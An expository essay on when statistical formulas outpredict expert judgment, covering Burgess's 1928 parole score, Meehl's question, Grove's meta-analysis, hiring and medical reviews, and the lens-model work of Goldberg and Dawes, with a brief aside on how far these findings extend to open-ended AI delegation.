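# When Statistical Prediction Beats Expert Judgment: The Task Conditions, and Which of Them Open-Ended AI Delegation Lacks

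## The question and the terms it needs

Statistical prediction combines information about a case by an explicit rule, such as a sum, an equation, a table or a trained model, so the same information always gives the same answer. In expert judgment, a trained person weighs the information in their head. Since the 1920s researchers have compared the two on parolees, students, psychiatric patients and others, and the rule has usually matched or beaten the expert. Older writers call the rule-based method "actuarial" or "mechanical" and the expert's method "clinical", because the dispute grew up among clinical psychologists. Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gave the dispute its standard form in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. The tasks in these comparisons share three features: few possible outcomes, many cases and a record of what happened. How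 far this result extends to other tasks depends on which of those features produced it.

### Burgess's parole score

The earliest known comparison came out of a scandal in Illinois. Inmates killed a deputy warden during a prison escape in 1926, and police who searched his office found letters showing that he and other officials had been selling parole (early release under supervision) for cash and political favours. The governor then appointed a commission of experts, which Stevenson and Cox (2026) describe in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*. One member was Ernest Burgess, a University of Chicago sociologist who sat in on a colleague's statistics course to improve his skills.

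Burgess read the official files of 3,000 paroled men, 1,000 from each of three Illinois institutions, looking for cues, which are pieces of information that help to predict an outcome. He used 21, including the offence, the man's age, his previous record, his work history, his nationality and his "social type", which might be "hobo" or "ne'er-do-well". Stevenson and Cox point out that almost all of them dated from around the time of sentencing; only the punishment record reflected how the man had behaved in prison. The criterion is the outcome, fixed in advance, that decides whether a prediction was right. Burgess's criterion was violation of parole. The base rate is the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs. At Joliet, one of the three institutions, it was 28.4 percent.

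To build the score Burgess split the men by each cue in turn. At Joliet 12.2 percent of those with a record of regular work violated parole, against 44.4 percent of those with no work record at all. A man whose group had a violation rate below the prison's base rate got one point for that cue, and a man in any other group got nothing. Burgess then added up the points, giving every cue the same weight. For the 1,000 Joliet men the totals came out like this (the head counts follow from the percentages that Burgess published):

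| Points | Men who kept parole | Men who violated it | Violation rate, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 67 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 14–15 | 137 | 3 | 2.2 |
| 13 | 83 | 8 | 8.8 |
| 12 | 90 | 16 | 15.1 |
| 11 | 85 | 25 | 22.7 |
| 10 | 58 | 30 | 34.1 |
| 7–9 | 161 | 126 | 43.9 |
| 5–6 | 28 | 57 | 67.1 |
| 2–4 | 6 | 19 | 76.0 |

Prison psychiatrists had made forecasts too, marking each man as likely to violate, unlikely to violate or uncertain. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) compares two of the psychiatrists with the score, counting ten points or more as a forecast of success. Meehl's book has the same percentages for the psychiatrists but different ones for the score, as the passages copied in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* show.

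| Forecaster | Percent right when predicting success | Percent right when predicting violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85 | 30 |
| Second psychiatrist | 80 | 51 |
| Score, Recht's figures | 86 | 51 |
| Score, Meehl's figures | 76 | 69 |

Both rows for the score can be calculated from the Joliet table. A cut at ten points gives Recht's figures, and a cut at seven gives Meehl's. With the higher cut, the score equals or beats both psychiatrists in both columns. Lowering the cut makes the score somewhat less accurate on successes but much more accurate on violations. A parole board's choice of cut should depend on how it weighs releasing a man who then offends against keeping a man in prison needlessly.

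The base rate of success at Joliet was about 715 in 1,000, so someone who predicted success for every man without opening a file would have been right that often. Predictions from the score are right 722 times in 1,000 with the cut at ten and 757 times with the cut at seven, a modest gain. The score is more useful in practice for sorting the men, because a board that uses the table can pick out a group of 68 of whom one violated parole and a group of 25 of whom 19 did. It could not do this by making the same prediction for everyone.

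The study is a flawed comparison of formula and expert. The psychiatrists could answer "uncertain", and readers cannot work out from Burgess's report how often they did. Meehl thought this favoured the psychiatrists, since the score had to produce a forecast for every man and they did not. The number of psychiatrists is also unsettled, though Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, count three. Their later literature review excluded some comparisons in which clinicians could reserve judgment and the formula could not, so the 1928 result serves better as an illustration than as proof.

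Burgess also tested the score on the men whose outcomes he had used to build it. A rule usually predicts such cases better than new ones, because it partly fits chance patterns in them. Researchers guard against this with cross-validation, which means testing the rule on cases that were not used to build it. Grove and Meehl consider the danger negligible for Burgess, arguing that experts had already settled which factors were favourable and that nobody had tuned the weights. They are right about the weights, but their first point fits Burgess's procedure poorly, since he used the same men's violation rates to decide which groups earned a point. The table therefore probably overstates the score's accuracy a little, though with 1,000 men and equal weights this can hardly explain a spread from 1.5 to 76 percent.

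Illinois began using the score within a few years. Laune's *A Technique for Developing Criteria of Parolability* reports that the state employed sociologists to apply the score to all male prisoners of the state penitentiary who came before the Parole Board, and that it soon seemed desirable to develop factors to supplement Burgess's.

### Meehl's question

Meehl asked whether an explicit rule or an expert's judgment is more accurate on average when both use the same information about each case and there is a small set of possible outcomes. He answered that the rule would do at least as well, and reviews of more than a hundred later studies have mostly supported him. Each part of the question limits what his answer covers.

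The expert and the formula need the same information so that the comparison tests how well each combines it. If a psychiatrist has interviewed the prisoner and the formula has only his age, a difference in accuracy could come from the interview rather than from how the facts were combined. Researchers have often relaxed this rule in the expert's favor. Grove and Meehl report that in most of the studies they reviewed, the clinician had all the formula's information and more, so a lack of data can't explain any cases in those studies where the formula was more accurate.

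"A small set of possible outcomes" means that the forecaster picks from a short list, as when predicting whether a man will violate parole or whether a student will pass. Recht stresses that Meehl thought clinical expertise essential for open-ended questions and never proposed doing away with clinicians, although critics have often read him that way.

Recht puts the most weight on the words "on average". The winner is whoever has the better mean score over all the cases, under a measure of accuracy that both sides accept beforehand, so an excellent forecast about one unusual patient counts as only one case among hundreds. Recht argues that agreeing to these terms nearly decides the contest. If the future resembles the past and only averages count, the best forecast for a group of cases whose records look alike depends on how often the outcome occurs in that group, and calculating such rates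 is a job for statistics. He calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that the metric determines the best procedure. The argument is sound, but it identifies the best forecast only for someone who already knows the rates. In practice, both the formula and the expert have to estimate them from past cases, and it takes experiments to find out which estimates them better.

The question is also about combining information, not collecting it. Burgess's score adds up points mechanically, but someone first had to read a file and decide that its subject was a ne'er-do-well. Recht notes that a clinician may have to watch a patient's face and write down what it shows before any rule can be applied. In one study in Meehl's book, excerpted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, people were needed to collect the information but could not usefully combine it. Skilled case readers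 went through records of first interviews and rated each case on several fairly complex factors. A crude index made from their ratings correlated .62 with the later outcome in the cases used to build it (0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one), and .52 in 47 new cases. The readers also made overall predictions from the same interviews, but these had no validity, and the readers did not agree with one another.

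So evidence that a formula combines facts better than an expert does not show that the work can be done without the expert. The evidence concerns only the step of combining facts, and in many jobs other people or other machines have to do the rest.

### Four conditions and three jobs

Burgess could make and test his score because parole in Illinois met four conditions, at least roughly. The relations between cues and outcomes were stable enough that a regular work record, for example, could be expected to predict success among next year's parolees as it had among last year's. There were many similar cases, so he could calculate a violation rate for each group of men. The criterion was fixed, so everyone could count violations the same way. There was also outcome feedback, because the parole office found out what the men did and recorded it.

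Any of these conditions can matter for three reasons. It may let somebody build a formula, let an expert become skilled through practice, or let an observer find out whether the formula or the expert predicts better. These reasons are easy to confuse because the classic studies often used one set of files both to build the formula and to compare it with the expert. One can distinguish them by asking who receives the information. For instance, when the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein name reliable cues and rapid feedback as conditions for trustworthy intuition, they are describing what the expert needs in order to learn.

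An imaginary prison psychiatrist examines men before release, writes an opinion on each and never learns what happened to them. The parole office records every outcome. A sociologist with access to the records can use this outcome feedback to build a score and to check the psychiatrist's old opinions. But the psychiatrist never receives the feedback, so examining more men doesn't improve the psychiatrist's judgment.

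Researchers can also build a formula without knowing the outcomes it will predict, but they need those outcomes to compare it with expert judgment. Grove and Meehl describe a 30-item scale that a researcher named Wittman published in 1941 for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Wittman set the weights by judgment, based on the importance that earlier studies had given the items. Writing the scale didn't require the new patients' results, but without them nobody could have known whether it predicted better than the hospital's psychiatrists.

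The effect of a missing condition therefore depends on what that condition was needed for. If nobody records outcomes, a formula may be hard to build, an expert may have had little chance to learn, and no one can show which of them is more accurate. The lack of a comparison is not evidence in favor of either the expert or the formula.

People now cite the old comparisons in arguments over how much human judgment to keep as AI systems take on broader work. Today's AI is related to the statistical rules Meehl defended, which Recht remarks were called machine learning a decade ago and are called AI now. But a parole score is used to choose between two answers. In open-ended delegation, a person gives an AI system a goal and leaves it to choose the steps, with no list of possible outputs and no complete definition of success. Meehl's findings do not cover such work. He thought it belonged to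 the clinician, but he formed that opinion when computers could read very little, so it does not settle the matter. Recht observes that large language models can now process detailed health records, and that the stock of machine-readable material keeps growing.

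## What the comparisons of formulas and experts found

Meehl's 1954 book covered about 20 comparisons. By his scoring, the clinicians did better in one, a 1953 study by Hovey and Stauffacher, and the formula did as well or better in all the others. That study's chi-square values, which measure how far a result departs from chance, turned out to be inflated, and Grove and Meehl think it should have counted as a tie. Meehl's 1957 article, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*, updated the count to 27 studies. The formula did better in 17, the two were about equal in 10, and the clinicians did better in none.

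In one of the early studies in these counts, Theodore Sarbin in 1943 compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted first-year grades from an aptitude test score and the student's high school record. The counsellors had both of these, plus notes from a preliminary interview, results from tests of interests and personality, and an eight-page form covering hobbies, siblings, the books at home and whether there was a quiet place to study. They then interviewed the student themselves. Their forecasts were about as accurate as the equation's for women but less accurate for men, for whom the equation accounted for 8 percentage points more of the variation in grades.

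The gap was much larger for Wittman's 30-item scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Grove and Meehl reprint its results for five grades of outcome, from full remission to no improvement. Their percentages imply that the scale was right for about 81 percent of the 343 patients and the hospital's psychiatrists for about 45 percent. The scale did worst with the 31 patients who improved slightly, but it was still right for 46 percent of them, compared with 34 percent for the psychiatrists. Hospital staff also judged the outcomes, and Grove and Meehl suspect that the earlier prognoses influenced those judgments, which would have helped the psychiatrists.

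### Putting 136 studies on one scale

Meehl counted Sarbin's small difference and Wittman's huge one as the same kind of result. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, also measured the size of the difference. They looked for every study in English since the 1920s that predicted human behaviour or health and reported the accuracy of at least one human judgment and one mechanical rule. They found 136 studies, which contained 617 separate comparisons.

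Some studies reported hit rates (the percentage of correct predictions) and others reported correlations, so the reviewers converted both to a common scale. A hit rate *p* becomes arcsin √*p*, and a correlation *r* becomes ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)]. The effect is the formula's converted score minus the clinician's, so a positive number means that the formula was more accurate. In the middle of the range, an effect of 0.1 is a difference of 9 or 10 points in hit rate, for example when the clinician is right 50 percent of the time and the formula 60 percent. For correlations, an example is the difference between .50 and .57. Near the ends of the range, the same effect represents fewer points of hit rate, so if the clinician is right 90 percent of the time, the formula has to be right about 95 percent of the time for an effect of 0.1.

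The reviewers took the median effect within each study, so that a study with dozens of comparisons still counted once. They called a study a win for one side if the effect was at least 0.1 and a tie if it was smaller, a cut that Grove and Meehl admit is somewhat arbitrary. Grove and Meehl's 1996 article gives an early summary of the same data, and one study moved to the ties between the two publications:

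| Count | Studies | Formula ahead | About equal | Expert ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meehl, 1957 | 27 | 17 | 10 | 0 |
| Grove and Meehl, 1996 | 136 | 64 | 64 | 8 |
| Grove and colleagues, 2000 | 136 | 63 | 65 | 8 |

Of the 71 decisive studies in the last row, 63 favored formulas and 8 favored experts. If the two were equally good and only luck separated them, the split should have been roughly even. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) quotes Meehl's 1986 remark about this kind of lopsidedness, that no other controversy in social science had so many varied studies "coming out so uniformly in the same direction".

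The formulas' advantage is consistent but small. Grove and colleagues put it at about 10 percent on average. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, which describes it the same way, gives an average effect of 0.12, barely above the reviewers' threshold for a difference worth noticing. Depending on how the reviewers analysed the data, the formula was substantially ahead in 33 to 47 percent of studies and the clinician in 6 to 16 percent. Meehl's 1996 preface to his book, copied in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, puts the clinician's share at no more than 5 percent, which is slightly too low even by the count least favourable to clinicians.

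Nearly half the studies were ties, so the overall result depends heavily on how ties are counted. Grove and Meehl would count them in the formula's favour because formulas usually cost less. Meehl once calculated that reaching a decision through a case conference at a Veterans Administration hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. But formulas aren't always cheaper. At the time of their article, a computerised interpretation of the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire, cost about $30. Most clinicians they had watched could interpret one in 10 to 40 minutes, which would cost $5 to $20 at $30 an hour.

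### What changed the size of the gap

Grove and Meehl found that schooling and experience did little to help clinicians against the formula. The judges in the 136 studies ranged from people who had probably not gone beyond high school to specialist physicians, and their experience of the task ranged from none to many years.

These results are averages, so individual clinicians may believe they are better than most. Grove and Meehl respond by imagining 20 studies with five clinicians each, in which one or two of the hundred clinicians beat the formula. No clinician could reasonably claim to be one of those exceptions without keeping a record of their own predictions. The best performer in a study may also just have been lucky, since the researchers have not tested that person again on new cases.

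Clinicians usually had more information than the formula, and never less, yet Grove and colleagues also found that the formula's advantage was much the same whether or not the clinician had additional data. Clinicians did relatively less well when their information included a clinical interview. Studies with interviews may differ from the others in several ways, so this does not prove that the interviews caused the worse results. The finding still makes it hard to argue that formulas did better only because researchers kept clinicians away from the patients.

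The kind of formula mattered somewhat. Weighted sums, in which stronger cues count for more, did better than unweighted sums. Grove and Meehl also examined "configural" formulas, in which the value of one cue changes the meaning of another, as when a high score on one scale of a questionnaire is alarming only if a second scale is also high. Clinicians often say they think this way. Configural formulas did better than the rest, but almost entirely because of a single study, in which Lewis Goldberg tested an enormous number of formulas against novice and expert readers of the MMPI. Without that study, the difference was about two percentage points.

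The eight studies that the clinicians won had no obvious feature in common and were spread over different subjects and professions. This disappointed the reviewers, who had hoped to find areas where clinicians do better and could specialise. In seven of the eight, the clinician had more information than the formula, and Grove and Meehl attribute all eight results to a combination of that advantage and chance. Their explanation is plausible, but seven out of eight is weak evidence for it because clinicians had more information in most of the 136 studies.

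### Hiring and admissions

Grove's review mixes so many subjects that it says little about how much a formula would help in any one of them. In 2013 Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, looked only at predictions of how people would do at work or in education. They found 17 studies with 25 samples. The experts were mostly assessors who had watched candidates do exercises and read their test results, or academic staff and counsellors with students' files. Each side's forecasts correlated with the eventual outcome as follows:

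| Outcome | Formula | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
| Advancement at work | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in training | .31 | .16 |
| Grade average | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic outcomes | .47 | .46 |

The formula's correlation with job performance is more than 50 percent higher than the expert's. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that an employer who hires 30 percent of applicants and combines test and interview results by judgment rather than by formula loses about a quarter of the improvement in hiring that those results could have brought.

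The formula had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 individual samples, sometimes by very little. In the other, a 1964 study of 38 students, faculty members' predictions had a correlation of .74, against .54 for the formula. The faculty members had a measure of the students' earlier achievement that the formula left out.

Some of the formulas' raw scores are implausibly high, however. In a 1974 study, an equation's predictions correlated .78 with the job performance of 35 Black employees, while the assessors' judgments correlated .35. An equation that combines interviews, exercises, ability tests and other measures can fit a lot of chance variation in a group of 35. Kuncel and colleagues therefore applied two corrections that lowered the scores of such equations. The milder one estimates how well the equation would predict with the best weights for the whole population. The stricter one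 estimates how well the weights from one sample would predict for new applicants. Under the stricter correction, the formulas' lead disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though the experts did not move ahead on either.

The stricter figure applies to an employer using an equation from a small sample for the first time. As the employer records more results and uses them to refine the weights, performance should move toward the milder figure. Part of the advantage in the table therefore depends on keeping these records.

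### Holt's objection

Robert Holt, a psychologist at New York University, was for decades the best-known critic of Meehl's conclusion. He argued that the studies were unfair to clinicians because the people who made the formula had usually studied the outcome, found which cues went with it and adjusted the formula to fit. The clinicians often had to predict something they had never studied, such as grades in a flying school, from whatever material the researcher gave them. Holt called this "naive" clinical prediction. He thought a fair test would use "sophisticated" clinicians, who had prepared for the task as thoroughly as the statistician had.

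Grove replies that most of the unfairness he could check favored the clinicians, since they usually had more information. He also excluded studies in which the formula and the clinicians made predictions about different people, because one side might have had easier cases.

This answers only part of what Holt said. He wanted clinicians to study which facts matter before making predictions, and having more facts about a patient is no substitute for that. Even a psychiatrist with 20 years of practice may never have followed up a single prediction of the kind tested in a study. The finding that experience made no difference therefore weakens Holt's argument less than it seems to.

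The hiring studies come closer to the test Holt wanted. Their experts knew the jobs and the organisations, and Kuncel and colleagues excluded results from formulas whose makers had first searched the data for cues that happened to work. The experts still did worse than the formulas. Holt was right that some early comparisons unfairly favoured the formula, but better-prepared experts and stricter rules for the formula reduced its advantage without reversing it.

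### Reviews since 2000

Two decades of further reviews have supported the general result in mental health and criminal justice but cast doubt on it in medicine. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) covered only mental health practitioners, drawing 92 effects from 67 studies over 56 years of research. Statistical methods were somewhat more accurate overall, and in the most rigorous group of studies, with 48 effects, they increased accuracy by 13 percent.

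Unlike Grove, Ægisdóttir and colleagues found that the result varied with what the practitioners were predicting and where the information came from. It also varied with the type of formula and the amount of information. An average such as 13 percent is therefore a poor guide to any particular clinic.

Predictions of offending have been studied more than almost any other kind, but for a long time the evidence was worse than people assumed. In 2021 Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined nine earlier reviews that all seemed to favour structured risk assessment over a professional's unaided judgment, but none had compared the two directly. Two thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89 percent had serious flaws. Many used a stand-in for judgment, such as a court's decision, which may reflect much besides the judge's estimate of risk.

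Viljoen's group then did the missing review, after registering its methods in advance. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, published in 2025, includes only studies that compared the two directly. There were 31 such studies, with 45,673 judgments of risk. The tools' total scores predicted offending significantly better than the unstructured judgments did. A total score is a mechanical rule much like Burgess's, but many of these tools need a trained person to rate the items first, and some are designed for the professional to make the final judgment using the items as a guide.

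A forecast can be better than a professional's and still be poor. Palo Alto University's summary of research on risk assessment reports that, on average, only 41 percent of the people whom tools for predicting violent offending classed as high risk went on to commit a violent offence. The tools were much better at identifying people who would not, with 91 percent of low-risk classifications correct.

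The old generalisation holds up least well in medicine. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 41 studies that compared doctors with statistical models at predicting patients' outcomes. Most of the studies measured discrimination, the ability to give higher risks to the patients who later have the bad outcome. The usual measure is the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome was given a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The median AUC was 0.73 for the models and 0.71 for the doctors.

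Of the 124 comparisons the reviewers could test for statistical significance, the models won 31, the doctors won 35 and 58 showed no significant difference. This is far from Grove's 63 to 8, and it doesn't support the claim that formulas usually beat doctors at ranking patients by risk. But the evidence is too weak to show that the doctors have caught up. The reviewers rated 39 of the 41 studies as at high risk of bias. They also counted comparisons, whereas Grove counted studies, so a few papers with many comparisons could have a large effect on the total.

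The models did better on calibration, which is how well the stated risks match what happens, though only four studies compared it. If a doctor gives each of a hundred patients a 20 percent chance of dying, about 20 of them will die if the estimates are well calibrated. A doctor can rank patients perfectly by risk and still give each of them an estimate that is twice too high. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) points out that psychologists have seldom studied the accuracy of probabilities, as opposed to yes-or-no forecasts. This is a serious gap, because a patient who is deciding whether to have an operation needs to know how big the risk is, not just that it is higher than someone else's.

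### What kinds of task these were

A review's results cover only the kinds of tasks that its inclusion rules allow. Grove and colleagues included only predictions about human behaviour and health, which they interpreted broadly enough to include the bankruptcy of firms. They excluded the weather, horse races and share prices. A meteorologist gets many cues and learns the next day whether it rained, and a trader bets against other people who have the same information. The figure of 63 to 8 doesn't show whether formulas do better or worse than experts at such work.

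Every study also needed an outcome that both the formula and the expert were trying to predict, and a way to express accuracy as a number. The reviewers dropped studies that reported only that the two methods did not differ significantly, because they could not calculate an effect from that. Researchers can check a counsellor's prediction of a student's grades against the actual grades, but they have no comparable record of whether the counsellor gave wise advice about what to study. The counts of wins and ties therefore could not include work like this, which has no agreed outcome.

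Grove and colleagues accepted a study if both sides had the same information or if one side had all of the other's information and more. They rejected studies in which each side had information the other lacked, a situation that is common in practice. In a hospital, for example, a doctor may have noticed how a patient walks, while a model uses ten years of laboratory results that the doctor has not read. The comparisons do not show which prediction the hospital should trust when the two disagree.

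The comparisons also don't settle whether adding the expert's opinion to the formula improves its forecasts. Grove and Meehl are impatient with the suggestion that clinicians use both methods. They argue that if an equation predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school and the dean's committee predicts failure, somebody still has to admit or reject the applicant. That is true of the final decision, but the committee's opinion could be one of the equation's inputs. It might improve the forecast even if the committee is less accurate than the equation on average, because the committee may know something the equation leaves out.

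Treatment decisions are a harder case for formulas. Clinicians often object that their job is to change what happens to a patient, not to predict it. Grove and Meehl answer that anyone who picks a treatment is predicting that it will do more good than the alternatives, and must still choose how to make that prediction. They are right, but choosing a treatment also requires knowing how the same patient would fare under different treatments, and a formula that forecasts relapse from past records may not contain that information. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* accepts that statistical predictions have consistently beaten clinical ones, but denies that this alone shows patients would do better if doctors followed guidelines instead of their own judgment.

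The comparisons also do not cover work such as writing a treatment plan or a legal argument, which has countless possible answers and where the main difficulty is thinking of a good one.

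## Why a formula makes better use of weak evidence

Formulas beat clinicians 63 times to 8 in Grove and colleagues' count, but we can't tell from the count why the clinicians were less accurate. A clinician may give the facts the wrong weights, or apply sensible weights inconsistently. The facts may also be too weak for anyone to predict the outcome well. Psychologists separate these possibilities with the lens model, which Egon Brunswik proposed in the 1950s. It relates both the outcome and the expert's judgment to the same facts, called cues, so researchers can measure how closely the expert's use of the cues matches their relationship to the outcome.

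### The lens model equation

A researcher starts with a set of cases for which there are numerical cues, an expert's judgments and the actual outcomes. Linear regression, a method for finding the weighted sum of cues that comes closest to a given set of numbers, then produces two equations. One predicts the outcomes from the cues, and the other predicts the expert's judgments from the same cues. In 1964 Hammond, Hursch and Todd worked out how the expert's accuracy depends on these two equations, and Tucker rewrote their result in the form that researchers still use:

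accuracy = *G* · *Re* · *Rs* + *C* · √(1 − *Re*²) · √(1 − *Rs*²)

Accuracy is the correlation between the expert's judgments and the outcomes. The other terms are correlations too:

- *Re* is the linear predictability of the task: the correlation between the outcomes and the best weighted sum of the cues.
- *Rs* is the expert's consistency: the correlation between the judgments and the weighted sum that best reproduces them.
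- *G* is the match between the expert's weights and the best ones: the correlation between the predictions of the two equations.
- *C* is valid knowledge that the weighted sums miss: the correlation between what remains of the outcomes and what remains of the judgments after subtracting the two equations' predictions.

"Consistency" is a slightly misleading name for *Rs*. Boredom and fatigue lower *Rs*, but so does a perfectly regular habit that a weighted sum cannot reproduce, such as interpreting one test score in light of another. *Rs* also falls if the expert uses facts that the researcher left out. When such habits or facts improve the judgments, the improvement appears in *C*.

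The equation holds arithmetically for any set of judgments, whether or not experts add up cues in their heads. *Brunswik’s fundamental principle explained* makes the same point as a criticism, because researchers who relied on regression ended up modelling the accuracy of judgments rather than the thinking behind them.

In an invented example, a college tutor predicts students' grades from a file of test scores and school marks. *Re* is .60, *G* is .80, *Rs* is .70 and *C* is .10. The first term of the equation is .80 × .60 × .70, or .336, and the second is .10 × .80 × .71, or .057. The tutor's accuracy is their sum, .39.

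The college could now replace the tutor with a model of the judge, which is a formula fitted to the tutor's own past judgments. The model applies the tutor's weights the same way every time, so *Rs* becomes 1 and the second term of the equation becomes zero. Accuracy is then *G* × *Re*, or .48. A formula with the best weights also raises *G* to 1, which brings accuracy to .60. The tutor would need a *C* of about .25 to match the model of their own judgments, and about .46 to match the formula with the best weights.

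| Forecaster | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Tutor | .39 |
| Model of the tutor | .48 |
| Best weighted sum | .60 |

It may seem odd that a copy of the tutor could do better than the tutor. The copy loses some real skill, because it leaves out whatever the tutor knows beyond the weighted sum, but it also loses the tutor's random errors. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, derived the condition under which the exchange pays:

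*G* · *Re* · (1 − *Rs*) > *C* · √(1 − *Re*²) · √(1 − *Rs*²)

The left side is the accuracy the expert loses by departing from their own weights, and the right side is the accuracy the model loses by ignoring everything else. If a weighted sum predicts the outcome perfectly, *Re* is 1 and the right side is zero, so any expert who has some valid knowledge but isn't perfectly consistent does worse than their own model. As *Rs* approaches 1, both sides shrink towards zero and the expert and the model become indistinguishable.

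### Goldberg's clinicians and their models

To see which side of the inequality is larger in practice, Goldberg reanalyzed judgments that Meehl had collected. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists with varying training and experience had read the MMPI profiles of 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics. Each profile consisted of 11 scale scores. The psychologists rated every patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, and Goldberg compared the ratings with the patients' actual diagnoses of psychosis or neurosis. Meehl had chosen this task because users of the MMPI believed that the two groups differed in the pattern of their scores, a difference that a simple sum ought to miss.

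For the typical psychologist, *Re* was .46, *G* was .68, *Rs* was .77 and *C* was .08. The ratings correlated .28 with the diagnoses, and the predictions of a model fitted to those ratings correlated .31. For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the model was more accurate than the psychologist, by at most .07. The other four psychologists beat their models by .01 or less.

Goldberg built his models only from the profiles and the ratings, without using any diagnoses. This makes the method attractive where outcomes are hard to get, and he gives the example of a suicide prevention centre whose staff seldom learn what became of a caller. He also tested the models on patients whose profiles he hadn't used to build them. Models built from half the profiles and tested on the other half still did better in 86 percent of the comparisons. Those built from only a tenth of the profiles, about 86 patients, did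 better in 72 percent.

One of the seven samples, with 181 patients, was a clear exception to the overall result. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated .20 with the diagnoses, but the model's predictions correlated only .13. *G* was just .24, so the psychologists weighted the evidence poorly, whereas *C* was .19. About half of the psychologists' accuracy came from something that a weighted sum could not copy, so the model left it out. A hospital that adopted models of its staff without checking any outcomes could not tell if the models were less accurate than the staff.

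Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists improved accuracy more than modelling each psychologist separately. The average rating correlated .35 with the diagnoses, and a model of the average did slightly worse, at .33. Random errors in different people's ratings tend to cancel out, which is probably why *Rs* rose to .89 for the average rating and little random error was left for a model to remove. But averaging requires all 29 people to read every profile.

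None of this brought the psychologists near the .46 of the best weighted sum. Removing inconsistency raised the typical psychologist from .28 to .31, and better weights would have added another .15. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a 2009 article by Kahneman and Klein, calls Goldberg's finding the most dramatic illustration of what inconsistency does to judgment. Inconsistency did lower accuracy in these data, but the wrong weights lowered it five times as much.

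### Equal weights and random weights

Goldberg thought that a model of a judge works because it follows the judge's sound policy more consistently than the judge does. Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, saw that this explanation needed another test. Any formula is perfectly consistent, so a model of the judge might do well even if the judge's weights are not especially good. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes reported a comparison with formulas whose weights did not come from a judge.

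He and Bernard Corrigan put all the cues in five data sets on a common scale, because adding a test score of 700 to a grade average of 3.5 would make no sense. They decided in advance whether each cue should count for or against the outcome. Then they drew the size of each weight at random, 10,000 times for each data set, and calculated the formulas' average accuracy. They also tried giving every cue the same weight.

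| What the judges predicted | Judge | Model of judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Grades, with students at Illinois as judges | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Grades, with students at Oregon as judges | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
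| Values of ellipses in an experiment | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | – |

The random formulas did about as well as the models of the judges, and clearly better in two of the five data sets. Formulas with equal weights beat the models every time. Dawes concluded that the judges' weights were no more valid than any others with the right signs, which weakens Goldberg's explanation. A model of a judge predicts better than the judge, but a formula that ignores the judge's opinion about the size of the weights usually does better than both.

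Some of these figures are less reliable than others. The .19 for faculty ratings measures how well an admissions committee's scores predicted professors' later ratings of the students, and Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students for that comparison because the committee had changed its rating scale. The ellipse figures come from a laboratory exercise in which people learned to estimate a value that the experimenters had calculated from each ellipse's size, shape and greyness. The exercise is still instructive because equal weights reached .97 even though the true rule multiplied the cues together in pairs. A plain sum can approximate a complicated rule as long as more of each cue always means more of the outcome.

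The size of the weights matters so little because different weighted sums of the same cues tend to rank cases in nearly the same order. If two cues are uncorrelated, a formula that gives the first twice the weight of the second correlates .80 with one that does the reverse. The correlation is higher when the cues are positively correlated, as school marks and test scores are. This no longer holds if a cue is weighted in the wrong direction or if the cues are negatively correlated.

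Equal weights even beat regression on new cases in three of the four data sets that allow the comparison. Regression has to estimate each weight from past cases, and with few cases it partly fits chance. Dawes estimates that regression needs 15 or 20 past cases per cue to predict new cases better than equal weights do. Goldberg had 861 patients for 11 scales, well above that ratio, and regression predicted much better there, with a correlation of .46 against .34 for equal weights.

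A good choice of cues could make up most of that difference. An earlier formula of Goldberg's adds three of the 11 scale scores and subtracts two others, without weighting them, and it correlated .44 with the diagnoses. That slightly overstates its accuracy, since he marks only three of the seven samples as uncontaminated by the work that produced the formula. Still, using five scales with the right signs predicted the diagnoses nearly as well as fitting weights to all 11.

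Dawes thinks people are good at picking out and recording relevant facts but bad at combining facts that have no common unit, so he would leave the combining to a formula. His best evidence is a study in which Hillel Einhorn asked doctors to examine biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. The doctors coded features of each slide and then rated the overall severity of the disease. These ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a regression equation that used the doctors' codes did predict survival.

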